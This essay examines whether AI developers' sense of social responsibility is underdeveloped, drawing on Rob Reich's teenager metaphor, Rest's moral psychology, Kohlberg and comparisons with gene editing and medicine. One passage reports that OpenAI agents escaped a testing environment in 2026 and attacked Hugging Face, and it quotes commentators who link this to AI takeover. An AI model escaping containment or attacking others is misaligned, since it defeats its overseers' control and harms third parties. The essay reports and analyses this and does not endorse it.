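# Is AI developers' sense of social responsibility underdeveloped? The claim, the evidence and the alternative explanations

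## What the claim says and where it comes from

Critics of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry say that AI developers' sense of social responsibility is underdeveloped. In their view, developers have gained great power over other people's lives without a matching sense that they must answer for its effects. Some who make this immaturity claim mean that individual researchers and engineers notice too little of what their systems do to others, or care too little about it. Others mean that the occupation lacks the rules, habits and penalties that older professions use to keep their members in line. A person can believe either claim without the other, and evidence for the claim about individuals may not support the claim about the occupation.

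The best-known wording is a comparison with teenagers by Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University. He made it in 2022 and again in 2023, each time about something different.

### Reich's two statements

Reich shares a name with Robert B. Reich, the US labour secretary under President Clinton, and some press coverage calls the philosopher "Robert" too. The philosopher's curriculum vitae (Reich, 2026) lists a doctorate in education, a master's degree in philosophy and eight years as faculty director of Stanford's Center for Ethics in Society. He was also associate director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) when he made both remarks. He later took leave from the university to advise the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024 and 2025.

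The earlier statement comes from a June 2022 interview on the institute's website, Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022). When the interviewer asked what he meant by calling AI and computer science "immature" in their professional ethics, Reich answered that "AI science is like a late-stage teenager". He said it had just discovered its extraordinary powers but lacked the fully developed frontal cortex (a late-maturing part of the brain that is important for planning and self-restraint) that might guide its risky behaviour and lead it to consider its broader social responsibilities. He explained that computer science began in the 1950s and 1960s, and that people with degrees in it became socially powerful only in the 2000s. He concluded that, compared with medicine or law, "the institutional norms for professional ethics in computer science are developmentally immature".

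Professional norms are shared rules of conduct that members of an occupation enforce on one another. Reich went on to talk mostly about enforcement. He asked whether anyone could name an AI scientist whose colleagues had ostracized them professionally because of a model, and in his experience almost nobody could. He imagined a model that predicts from a person's face how likely they are to commit a crime. Reich equated such work with race science and with phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. He thought its author would lose no professional opportunities, whereas biologists had shunned a colleague who broke their limits on gene editing. He gave little credit to individual companies' own codes of conduct, because a practice that one company forbids can continue at another. He wanted prominent scientists to speak up for a common code, and he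 wanted something like the review boards that vet research on human subjects. He also wanted developers to show that the risk of bias was minimal before they put a model to use, and he wanted outside auditors with the skill to check.

The argument is about the field's institutions and does not depend on what any developer feels. Even if every AI researcher were conscientious, Reich's question about who had lost their standing could get the same answer. His evidence is limited because he was reporting an impression, as he acknowledged. The shortage of people who have lost their standing might also have a cause other than the field's immaturity. Colleagues can expel someone for breaking a rule only once they agree on the rule, and AI researchers may disagree about which work is wrong for reasons that have little to do with the age of their field. Still, anyone can check the claim by looking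 for review boards, penalties and expulsions.

Reich's later statement needs different evidence. In May 2023 the technology news site Futurism reported that he had told Esquire magazine, "AI researchers are more like late-stage teenagers." He said they were newly aware of their power in the world, "but their frontal cortex is massively underdeveloped", and their social responsibility "as a consequence is not so great".

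The 2023 wording compares a group of people, rather than a field, to a teenager. It also describes a larger shortfall, with a cortex that is "massively underdeveloped" rather than not fully developed. More important, it changes the explanation. In 2022 Reich had explained the missing cortex as a set of norms that the field lacked. Taken at face value, the 2023 wording means that researchers do poorly on social responsibility because something is missing in them. The claim is now known by the phrase "sense of social responsibility", but Futurism prints "sense of" in square brackets, which usually means that an editor added the words. Without them, the remark could be about how responsible researchers feel or about how responsibly they act. The two can differ, since people who feel responsible sometimes behave badly, and others behave well mainly because they fear a lawsuit.

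Reich's historical reason, that computer science is young and its graduates came into power recently, is a fair reason to expect the field's shared rules to lag, but not to expect a forty-year-old engineer to have the judgement of a seventeen-year-old. Inferring this about individual engineers is the fallacy of division, which assumes without argument that a property of a whole belongs to each of its parts. An orchestra founded last year, for example, may have many veteran players.

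The 2023 remarks are weak evidence that Reich had changed his mind. They are a few spoken sentences that most readers saw second-hand, and Futurism reports that he was comparing AI with older biomedical technology, as he had the year before. Speakers who say "researchers" often mean "research". His later criticism on the podcast Pretrained was also about institutions, specifically the legal forms that the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen. The 2022 interview is therefore the better guide to what he thinks. But the 2023 sentence is shorter and ruder, and a reader who sees it alone will take it as a judgement of the researchers themselves.

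Futurism read it that way. Its article first took up the comparison, saying that teenagers take risks and think themselves invincible, and that people in AI keep building a technology that they say might annihilate humanity. It then objected that the leaders of the AI race are not teenagers, that their frontal cortexes are mostly developed, and that they make their choices consciously, as adults. This is a good objection to the 2023 wording. Comparing adults with adolescents insults them, but it also excuses them, since most people blame a seventeen-year-old less than an adult for the same act. The objection does not refute the 2022 argument. Adults who choose consciously may well work in a field without shared rules, and their choices then matter more because nothing else would prevent the release of a bad idea.

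The metaphor has since shifted again, in an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called *The Adolescence of Technology*. A Techstrong column, *Part I: When Power Grows Faster Than Wisdom*, praised him for not pretending that good intentions are enough. In Amodei's essay the adolescent is humanity, which is about to receive more power than its institutions may be mature enough to handle. If everyone is immature, the word no longer distinguishes AI developers from other people.

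### Developers, executives and two kinds of explanation

AI developers are the researchers and engineers who build AI systems. Company executives decide what those people work on, when a product goes on sale and how much testing comes first. The two groups overlap slightly; Amodei, for example, was a researcher before he ran a company. Many developers work in universities or small firms, but most current criticism concerns the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

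Critics switch from one group to another without saying so. Reich spoke of researchers, and Futurism responded with a remark about the people in charge. In *The Oppenheimer of Our Age*, a profile for New York magazine, Weil (2023) asked whether the public knows enough about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who says the AI he is creating could destroy civilisation while he speeds up its development. The question is reasonable, but the answer would reveal little about the engineers he employs, some of whom may disagree with him and most of whom do not decide when products launch.

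A further distinction is between dispositional explanations, which attribute conduct to the character, judgement or feelings of the people involved, and institutional explanations, which attribute it to incentives, competition, authority and rules that would affect almost anyone in the same position. Suppose a team releases a model after a week of testing when it needed a month. A dispositional explanation might be that the team did not much care who might get hurt. An institutional one might be that a rival was about to launch, superiors had set the date, and no rule required the other three weeks.

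In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the legal scholar Sharma (2025) combined both kinds of explanation. She argued that the heart of the AI problem lies with its creators, the engineers, who either lack the knowledge to make better systems or have instructions not to make them. Lack of knowledge is the engineers' own shortcoming, though one of skill more than of conscience, while the instructions come from their employers. Sharma puts more weight on the employers' role, since she sees engineers as acting on behalf of companies in pursuit of profit. Her remedy, a licensed profession with its own standards, is meant to turn "an individual engineer's desire to do good into a culture of social responsibility". This assumes that engineers already want to do good, so although Sharma puts them at the centre of the problem, she does not accuse them of lacking good will.

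Other critics link the two explanations causally. In *the Oppenheimer Principle revisited* (2023), the essayist Alan Jacobs borrowed the economist Thorstein Veblen's idea of "trained incapacity", a blindness that people acquire through the training that makes them good at their work. Jacobs held that a narrow technical education and strong incentives had deformed the people in charge of the large technology companies until they could no longer perceive the consequences of their research or act responsibly towards them. He called them "moral idiots", a judgement of character about as harsh as any in the debate, but the cause he gives is institutional. If he is right, replacing the present leaders would help only for a while, since the same schooling and rewards would deform their successors. His evidence is thin, consisting mostly of a remark by Altman and the record of social media companies.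 He infers what executives can perceive from what their companies do, but an executive who saw the harm clearly and went ahead for the money would leave the same record.

Direct contact with developers gives a more mixed picture. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, has been meeting AI developers and company leaders in Silicon Valley. In the NPR report *The philosopher trying to teach ethics to AI developers* (KIOS, 2026), she recalled occasionally being told it was "cute" of her to think virtue and justice were still relevant. But she found most developers open and curious, and many of them conflicted about their work. People who agree to talk to a visiting philosopher are probably not a fair sample of AI developers, but the conflict many of them feel is hard to reconcile with the view that the whole group has yet to notice its responsibilities.

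### Earlier versions of the complaint

The worry is about as old as the computer. In January 1947 The Atlantic Monthly printed a letter by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. A researcher working on guided missiles had asked him for a paper he had written for the government during the war. Wiener refused, though he told the man he was free to ask the government for it and so knew that refusing might change nothing. He wrote that scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb had put unlimited powers in the hands of the people they were "least inclined to trust" with them. He thought that sharing scientific information was no longer necessarily innocent after Hiroshima, and he did not expect to publish any more work that might do damage in the hands of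 militarists.

Wiener's letter makes it harder to infer the state of developers' consciences from the youth of their field. Computing had hardly begun and had no real professional norms, yet one of its founders already held a demanding view of what he owed to strangers. The letter also shows how little one person's conscience achieves without such norms, since Wiener's bound only him and the next person the missile engineer wrote to was free to send whatever he liked.

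The closest precedent for the 2023 teenager is a character in a book by another MIT professor, Joseph Weizenbaum. In the 1960s Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and it disturbed him how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he described the "compulsive programmer", a bright, dishevelled young man who sits at the console until he nearly drops. Weizenbaum distinguished him from a professional who merely works long hours. The professional writes a program to solve a problem and is glad when it is solved, while the compulsive programmer uses the problem as a pretext for more time with the machine. Weizenbaum attributed the compulsion to the power of laying down every law inside a program and having the machine obey without question. He compared this compulsion to that of a compulsive gambler.

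This is a dispositional explanation, and it already included youth, new power and weak restraint half a century before Reich's remark. It rests on what Weizenbaum saw around him, and he gave no count of how many programmers fitted the description. The lone enthusiast at a university console also differs from a salaried engineer at a frontier lab, whose work passes through colleagues, managers and lawyers. But both can become so absorbed in a technical problem that they neglect to ask what the solution is for.

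J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, had expressed that idea in 1954 at the hearing on his security clearance. He was explaining why scientists' resistance to the hydrogen bomb had faded once a workable design appeared. In the passage that Jacobs quotes, he said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and you argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. Jacobs generalized this into an "Oppenheimer Principle" and added a second part, that people who look forward to technological control over human beings always picture themselves as the controllers.

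In this remark, Oppenheimer described an order of events in which scientists build something first and argue about it later. He was not quite saying that they lack a sense of responsibility, since they may argue in earnest. The practical problem is that by then the thing exists, and other people may have the power to decide its use. His "you" includes any able person faced with a beautiful problem, not just himself, which makes the pull of the work look less like a defect of character than a predictable hazard of the job.

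Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, told The New York Times when he left Google in May 2023 that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line when asked about working on potentially dangerous technology, but no longer did. This is one man's account of his own motives, so it cannot show how common the attitude is. Unlike Reich's comparison and Jacobs's diagnosis, though, it comes from inside the profession. Hinton was 75 at the time, so adolescence does not explain why he had continued the work for so long.

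### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could kill all humans, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued an executive order on independent oversight of AI companies. Pinney (2026) reported in *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom’s AI advisory group* that Reich is one of the four experts advising on that order. He told her that a testing environment no agent could escape would be a "band-aid", that better measurement of AI systems and better-informed policymakers were the sounder answer, and that "we're no longer in the realm of the hypothetical".

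## What a sense of social responsibility consists of

Critics who call AI developers' sense of social responsibility underdeveloped rarely say what that sense consists of. Psychologists who study moral conduct have divided it into parts, and a person can have some parts without the others.

### Rest's four components

James Rest, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, proposed in 1983 that moral conduct depends on four capacities. Moral sensitivity is noticing that a situation raises a moral question and recognising whom it affects. Moral judgement is working out which action is right. Moral motivation is putting that action ahead of other things one wants, such as money or a promotion. Moral character is the persistence and skill to carry it out.

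Rest thought that even well-meaning people could fail at any of these. His colleague Muriel Bebeau (2008), in *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism*, wrote that people fail when they miss the moral problem, talk themselves into an elaborate justification, put their own concerns first, or lose the will to act. Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. One engineer has never thought about sick users. Another has thought about them and decided that a disclaimer in small print is enough. A third knows that the release is wrong but wants the bonus, and a fourth means to object but says nothing at the meeting. The public cannot tell from the release alone which of these failures led to it.

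The four capacities also seem to vary quite independently of one another. Di You, a doctoral student at Minnesota, compared 120 dental students' scores on tests of all four. Bebeau reports that the correlations ranged from 0.004 to 0.26. Even at 0.26, one score accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. The correlations are probably low partly because the tests are imperfect. Still, a researcher who reasons well about AI ethics may be poor at noticing whom a particular product will hurt.

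Bebeau also tested 41 dentists whom a licensing board had disciplined and sent to her for instruction in ethics. She found a weakness in at least one capacity in 38 of them, though this number is hard to interpret without a figure for dentists who had never been disciplined. The eight who had given specialist treatment below the accepted standard scored acceptably on sensitivity but poorly on judgement. Others had defrauded insurers or Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes. Their test results suggested what Bebeau calls an "unbounded sense of responsibility toward others" rather than greed, since they had cheated the system to get patients the care they needed.

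People who make the immaturity claim usually assume that people would behave better if they felt more responsible. The dentists are a counterexample. An AI developer who feels personally answerable for the whole future of humanity might also decide that the task is too important for ordinary rules to apply.

### Feeling responsible, being answerable and being afraid

Felt responsibility is a person's sense that they are partly answerable for the effects of their work. Among Rest's components, it is closest to motivation. Bebeau reports a long-standing view among developmental psychologists that seeing themselves as responsible moves people from knowing the right thing to doing it. She had also studied ten dentists with exceptional records of service. Late in their careers, they regarded serving the community as something they had to do, and they recalled seeing their duties differently when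 they were young.

Accountability means having to answer to others who can demand an explanation or impose a penalty, regardless of how one feels. Legal liability is a narrower kind of accountability, in which a court can punish someone or order them to pay damages. Liability and guilt can occur separately, since a company may be liable for a defect that troubled none of its staff, and an engineer may feel guilty about something legal.

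Worry is only an uneasy belief that something bad may happen, and people can worry about asteroids without thinking they are to blame for them. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* reports. If he was right about his colleagues, they were worried, but it would take separate evidence to show that they also felt responsible.

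### Three invented engineers

Ruth works at a frontier lab, making large models more capable, though she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that such models will eventually kill most people. She is sensitive to at least this danger. If she thinks the work is wrong and stays for the salary, her motivation has failed. If she has decided to object and keeps putting it off, the weakness is in her character. She may also have concluded that somebody worse would do the job if she left, which could be sound judgement or one of the elaborate justifications that Rest had in mind. She may also fear the catastrophe without feeling responsible for it, because she thinks of it as something "the industry" would cause.

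Tom works on a companion chatbot and thinks that talk of machines wiping out humanity is silly. His manager asks him to make the chatbot plead with lonely users when they try to leave, because longer conversations bring in more money. Tom refuses and explains why, although he may be denied a promotion for it. In this case he shows all four of Rest's components without sharing Ruth's fear. He lacks sensitivity to the risk of extinction only if that risk is real, in which case he has missed the largest moral problem of his working life.

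Karin, a hypothetical developer, completes every safety review, reports every fault that company policy tells her to report, and never thinks about the people who use the product. Her employer can hold her to account for everything she does, but she feels no responsibility. Bebeau calls this "being moral without being ethical", meaning that a person's behaviour fits the norms but the person has never reflected on them. Users have little to complain about while the policy covers what Karin is building, but where no rule exists, her conscience will not stop her from harming them.

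If AI has as few shared rules as Reich says, Karin will meet such cases often, and her indifference will be more dangerous than it would be in a well-regulated hospital. Better rules would make her less dangerous without changing her feelings. Ruth and Tom already care but disagree about the facts, so they would need something different.

### Can people be ranked by moral maturity?

Calling someone's moral sense "underdeveloped" implies a scale of development with a better and a worse end. The best-known scale is the work of the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who began in the 1950s. He gave people dilemmas, such as whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug to save his wife's life, and he scored the reasons they gave instead of the choice they made. He sorted the reasons into six stages:

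1. avoiding punishment
2. self-interest and fair exchange
3. loyalty to people close to one and the wish for their approval
4. law and social order
5. rights and agreements that a whole society could accept
6. principles that one would accept without knowing which person in the situation one was going to be

Kohlberg held that people move through these stages one at a time, in the same order in every culture, and that higher stages are morally better. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) kept the moral ranking but replaced the step-by-step progression with a gradual shift in the weight people give to three ways of thinking. Personal-interest thinking combines Kohlberg's second and third stages, norm-maintaining thinking corresponds to the fourth, and "postconventional" thinking, which appeals to shared ideals that anyone may question, corresponds to the top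 two.

Rest devised the Defining Issues Test (DIT) in the 1970s as a quicker alternative to Kohlberg's interviews, in which hardly anyone reached the top stages. The test presents six dilemmas, with 72 considerations in all. In the Heinz dilemma, one consideration is whether the community's laws will be upheld, and another is whether a loving husband would naturally steal. People rate how important each consideration is and then rank the top four for each dilemma. The best-known score is the share of their choices that appeal to moral ideals.

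Rest and colleagues report that education accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in Defining Issues Test scores, in samples that run from junior high school to doctorates. In one review, 32 of 47 measures of behaviour had a statistically significant link with the scores. Many AI developers have spent a long time in education, so they would probably score well. High scores would be only weak evidence against the immaturity claim, because the test covers moral judgement, one of Rest's four components. Bebeau's *The defining issues test and the four component model* warns that studies of professional education usually measure judgement and neglect the other three. A researcher in NASPA's *Why use the four component model to examine moral character development* said that this is partly because the test is relatively easy to use and suits statistical analysis.

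Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected to the scale itself. *In a Different Voice* (1982) pointed out that he had based his stages on interviews with boys, and argued that he ranked reasoning about rights and rules above reasoning about care and relationships, which she heard more often from women. On her view, a low score may reflect a different but no less mature moral outlook. Rest and colleagues answer that sex accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation in DIT scores. This addresses the worry that women score lower, but not the complaint about care. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT* puts concern for good relationships alongside direct advantage to oneself under personal interest, the lowest of the three categories.

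Rest and colleagues also narrow their claim by saying that Kohlberg's approach works best for "macromorality", which concerns laws, institutions and dealings among strangers, and less well for "micromorality", which concerns how people treat those they meet. Social responsibility is mostly macromorality, since AI developers never meet most of the people their products affect. But Tom refused his manager's request because he could picture a lonely person at a keyboard, and a theory that ranks care low may undervalue the habit of mind that made him notice the harm.

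Jonathan Haidt doubts that reasoning has much to do with moral judgement. Bebeau summarises his 2001 article, *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, as saying that people often act on intuition and reason afterwards to persuade others. If so, a scale of moral reasoning may partly measure how well people persuade others, and an engineer could score at the top of it while behaving badly. *Moral Schemas and Tacit Judgement* (Narvaez and Bock, 2002) partly answers this by saying that the DIT measures a largely intuitive, non-verbal understanding, because people taking it only have to recognise a consideration as important. This defends the DIT better than it defends Kohlberg's interviews. Rest had already accepted part of Haidt's point when he listed persuasive self-justification among the ways that well-meaning people go wrong.

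DIT scores also correlate with political attitudes, at between 0.40 and 0.65, and people who favour postconventional reasons tend to be more liberal. Rest and colleagues hold that moral judgement and politics are separate but often go together, as height and weight do. They may be right, but a critic who used such a scale to call developers immature would have to show that the verdict did not partly reflect the developers' political views.

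### Underdeveloped compared with what?

People who agree on a scale can still disagree about how high someone should be on it. Suppose Tom is 27. An absolute standard might require him to ask who each feature could hurt. He falls short because he thought hard about lonely users only when his manager's request was blatant.

He may do rather well compared with other young professionals. The psychologist Robert Kegan developed a way to use long interviews to rate how far people's sense of who they are has grown beyond their own needs and wants. Bebeau reports that in one study, 37% of cadets graduating from West Point, the US Army's academy, were still mostly concerned with themselves, and nobody who worked with those cadets saw them as effective leaders. In an unpublished study, Scott Snook and colleagues found the same level in 10 of 26 students starting a highly selective business degree.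 Using essays, a rougher method, Bebeau and two colleagues judged that only about 37 of 97 new dental students had a more developed moral self. She adds that the most advanced levels, where personal and professional values form a whole, are rare before midlife.

These are small studies of American trainees. But if AI researchers in their twenties thought mainly about their own careers, that would not set them apart from future officers, managers and dentists.

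A comparison with the public could also mislead, because the public changes over time. Bebeau and Stephen Thoma found that American students' DIT scores had fallen over the previous two or three decades and that students gave more weight to personal interest. An engineer of Tom's age could therefore score lower than older people but the same as former classmates who never worked at a computer company.

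The most demanding comparison is between Tom's sense of responsibility and his power. A careless design choice that seriously harms one user in 100,000 will probably harm nobody in a program with a thousand users, but it will harm about a thousand people in one with 100 million. If the chatbot's audience grows that much, a conscience that was adequate when Tom was hired will no longer be adequate, even though he has not become a worse person. Reich's metaphor is mainly about this gap between conscience and power. Defenders may be right that developers are as conscientious as anyone else, but that does not answer his point.

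### The excuse problem

In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) the US Supreme Court barred the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18, partly because young people more often have an "underdeveloped sense of responsibility". The court treated this as a reason for leniency, but critics of AI developers now make nearly the same charge to condemn adults. Futurism identified the problem when it objected that grown people were making conscious choices. The comparison with teenagers holds only if developers cannot grasp what they are doing, which would make them less to blame for it.

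How much blame people deserve for a moral failing depends on which of Rest's components they lack. An engineer who could not have noticed a harm is hardly to blame for ignoring it, but one who noticed it and preferred the bonus doesn't have that excuse. Jacobs's charge of "trained incapacity", though harshly worded, therefore excuses technology leaders more than a charge of greed would.

Critics can avoid the problem by arguing that adults are often to blame for their own ignorance. A doctor who never read about a drug's side effects cannot defend herself by saying she didn't know, and well-paid developers can likewise find out whom their systems hurt. Critics can also direct the charge at the field, as Reich did in 2022. The blame then falls mostly on senior people who could have created shared rules but did not.

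The excuse also matters less to critics whose main aim is regulation. Immaturity can reduce blame and still justify more supervision. Parents do not blame a fifteen-year-old for being fifteen, but they do not hand over the car keys either. Critics who call developers immature therefore concede little if they want outside control of AI companies, and much more if they want the developers to feel ashamed.

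### Responsible for which harms?

Ruth and Tom would each think the other irresponsible, and critics of the industry disagree in much the same way about what counts as irresponsible. For Coxon, it means gambling with everyone's life in a race to build machines that can improve themselves. Common Dreams' *AI as War, Surveillance, and Environmental Disaster* also accuses AI's creators of losing sight of their responsibility, but the harms in its title are already happening.

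Some writers go further and argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from such harms. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect, Philip Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. He was dismayed that so few people examined where the claims came from, whether made by Coxon or by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%. He writes that most people assumed the technology's makers must know best. Ball would rather challenge this framing of the subject than argue about the probabilities.

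The argument's most serious example comes from The Nation's article on present threats, which argues that fear of disobedient machines helps people avoid thinking about machines that obey. The article cites the journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported in 2024 that the Israeli army had used an AI tool called Lavender to list people to kill in Gaza, and had bombed many of them at home with their families. An earlier article in Scientific American responded to a 2023 statement on extinction risk, signed by hundreds of industry leaders, by listing more everyday harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care.

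The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* connects the dispute to accountability, borrowing the writer Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for something that lets people pass on blame until nobody bears it. The article argues that the more people discuss what a future AI might decide, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing now. This is plausible, but examples of neglected harms cannot establish a claim about where public attention goes. The article also concedes that the latest alarm has more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation, which suggests that fear of extinction can draw attention to the makers as well as away from them.

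Events in 2026 have also made the two kinds of harm harder to separate. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* treats that summer's hacking incidents as warnings of catastrophe. It quotes Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, as saying it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The percentage is her impression and wasn't measured. But the attack had a real victim, and OpenAI was running the agents, so someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy can still ask who at the company should answer for it.

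Cal Newport takes roughly that position in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and thinks the mayhem is entirely avoidable. Based on conversations with people connected to the companies, he believes that a commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their irresponsible behaviour. His evidence is informal, but if he is right, some developers resemble the dentists who committed fraud for their patients' sake, and a stronger sense of mission would make these developers behave worse.

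Critics will therefore interpret evidence about developers' fears differently. If a survey found that most developers worried about extinction, some readers would see this as a sign of conscience. Ball probably wouldn't, since he thinks the technology companies now seem to believe their own myth.

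## The comparison with medicine, biology and other professions

Reich's comparison with a teenager depends on an argument about professions, which he made in his 2022 interview with Stanford HAI. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Older professions such as medicine and law have norms of conduct that their members enforce on one another.
2. Such norms take a long time to grow, and computer science dates only from the 1950s and 1960s.
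3. AI research therefore has few norms that anyone enforces.
4. Without them, little stops AI researchers from doing risky work or prompts them to consider what they owe to society.

His 2023 remark, taken literally, adds that the researchers themselves have a weak sense of responsibility as a result.

Most of Reich's evidence came from biology. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, has described waking from a nightmare and wondering what would happen if Hitler had it. According to Reich, she then helped bring biomedical researchers and their professional societies together, and they adopted a moratorium on germline editing, which changes eggs, sperm or embryos in ways later generations can inherit. When a researcher used CRISPR on human embryos a few years later, other scientists immediately ostracized him, every professional meeting disinvited him,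 no journal would publish him, and the Chinese government eventually imprisoned him.

Reich also pointed to medicine's permanent institutions. Hospitals have ethics committees, review boards vet biomedical research, and someone who invents a drug in a garage cannot test it on people without approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). AI developers could train a model however they pleased and release it to anyone. Reich thought medicine's norms were a place to start, but that they would need to be adapted for AI.

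### What happened in gene editing

The researcher in Reich's story was He Jiankui, of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, by the biologists Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, gives a first-hand account that differs from Reich's. They helped to organise the second international summit on human genome editing, held in Hong Kong in November 2018, and had invited He to speak before they knew about his experiment. When they arrived, they learned that twin girls had been born a month earlier from embryos he had edited. A few of the organisers questioned him and concluded that he had acted irresponsibly, but they kept him on the programme for the sake of scientific openness. He spoke to about 400 attendees and nearly 100 reporters and photographers, while more than a million people watched online.

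The most important meeting in He's field let him speak, though others may have disinvited him. David Baltimore, who chaired it, then called the experiment irresponsible and said there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". Reich cites the case as a success for professional norms. Both men have a point, since the norms led to swift condemnation but did not prevent the experiment.

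The rule was also narrower than Reich suggests, because it concerned clinical use. The statement that the US National Academies published after the first summit, in December 2015, set conditions for clinical use and said that no proposed use yet met them. The conditions included resolving the questions of safety and effectiveness and reaching broad agreement in society that the use was appropriate. Biologists continued to edit embryos in the laboratory, and Nature published one such study in 2017. He Jiankui broke the rule by using edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

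Scientists were also less united than the story implies. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Calling for “More than a Moratorium” on Human Germline Modification* compared three early statements by scientists and found that the statements called for different kinds of moratorium. Even in Hong Kong, George Daley, dean of Harvard Medical School, argued that the technique was ready for responsible use in clinics, according to a reporter's tweet reproduced in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Gene Editing* (2018). Daley disagreed with colleagues about how long the restriction should last, though he was not defending He Jiankui's experiment.

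The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) said that He's procedure had "failed to conform with international norms". It also said that scientists would have to establish enforceable standards of professional behaviour, among other things, before clinical trials could begin. So when He ran his experiment, leading scientists had written down a norm for gene editing, but the field had much less of the enforcement that Reich says AI lacks, and the heaviest penalty came from the Chinese state.

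The rest of Reich's example is still useful. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge call the 2015 statement a guidepost because they knew from it what to say when the news broke. They know of no further attempts to create edited babies, though they are reluctant to credit the summit statements for that. An AI researcher who wanted to condemn a colleague's model would find it harder to name the rule the colleague had broken.

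### What medicine has that AI lacks

By 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many had adopted principles close to the four standard ones in medical ethics. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argued that this agreement would achieve less in AI than in medicine, because AI development lacked four things that make medical principles work.

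Doctors and hospitals may disagree about what health is, but they are all supposed to work for the patient's benefit, and the law gives doctors a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. A bank that buys a system for scoring loan applicants, the applicants and the company that built the system may all want different things from it, and the company's main fiduciary duty is to its shareholders. Mittelstadt thinks this makes ethical decisions competitive rather than cooperative.

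Medicine also has a long history of arguing about what makes a good doctor. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, was mostly about professional conduct and a paternalistic duty to do patients good, and later versions gave more weight to patients' right to decide for themselves. The codes of the two main computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, are short and theoretical by comparison. AI developers come from many disciplines, and unlike surgeons, who usually find out when an operation has gone wrong, they may never see the results of their decisions. An engineer who adjusts a hiring model, for example, may never learn which applicants it rejected. Mittelstadt cites research linking distance from potential victims with more unethical behaviour.

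Third, medicine has tested methods for turning a principle into a decision. Ethics committees, professional boards and past cases help a doctor work out what respect for autonomy requires for a particular patient. "Fairness" in a hiring model could mean several incompatible things, and the developer usually has to choose among them without such help.

Finally, patients can sue doctors for malpractice, and medical boards can take away a doctor's licence. The ACM and the IEEE can expel a member, but that person can still work in most countries, which don't require software engineers to hold a licence. In *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022) asked how anyone could impose standards on an occupation that the law does not recognise.

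Mittelstadt's list improves on Reich's argument by separating the problems time might fix from those it won't. An occupation gains history and better methods as it ages. But even after two hundred years, the AI industry could still have no patients and no licences, and could still be selling systems to banks for use on other people. Teenagers will probably mature with time, but that part of the metaphor does not fit an occupation whose main problem may be whom it works for.

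The comparison also makes medicine look better than it is. Mittelstadt concedes that medical codes have not entirely prevented negligence, that hospitals have budgets to balance and that private companies develop many new treatments. He calls these similarities to AI superficial because strict regulation keeps profit from overriding the health of patients and research participants. The difference therefore depends largely on law. A chemist at a drug company resembles an AI developer much more closely than a family doctor does, since she usually has no patients and needs no medical licence. Nobody relies mainly on her sense of vocation, and the company cannot sell what she makes until regulators have seen trial results.

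Mittelstadt supports licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. But he warns that codes for individual professionals draw attention to unethical people and away from unethical organisations and business models. The same warning applies to the immaturity claim when critics direct it at individuals. Large teams build AI systems, and a fault can rarely be traced to one member. This may be another reason Reich's listeners could not name an AI scientist whom colleagues had cast out. He Jiankui was the identifiable leader of an experiment that colleagues could easily condemn, whereas a harmful recommendation system may have no such person behind it.

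### How the older fields got their rules

The history of medicine suggests that good norms for research on human beings do not simply develop as a profession ages. Doctors had the Hippocratic Oath from antiquity and, in the United States, a national code from 1847. Neither prevented the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in rural Alabama from 1932 to 1972 and withheld effective treatment. The study continued for 25 years after the Nuremberg Code set out principles for experiments on people in 1947, following the atrocities of Nazi doctors.

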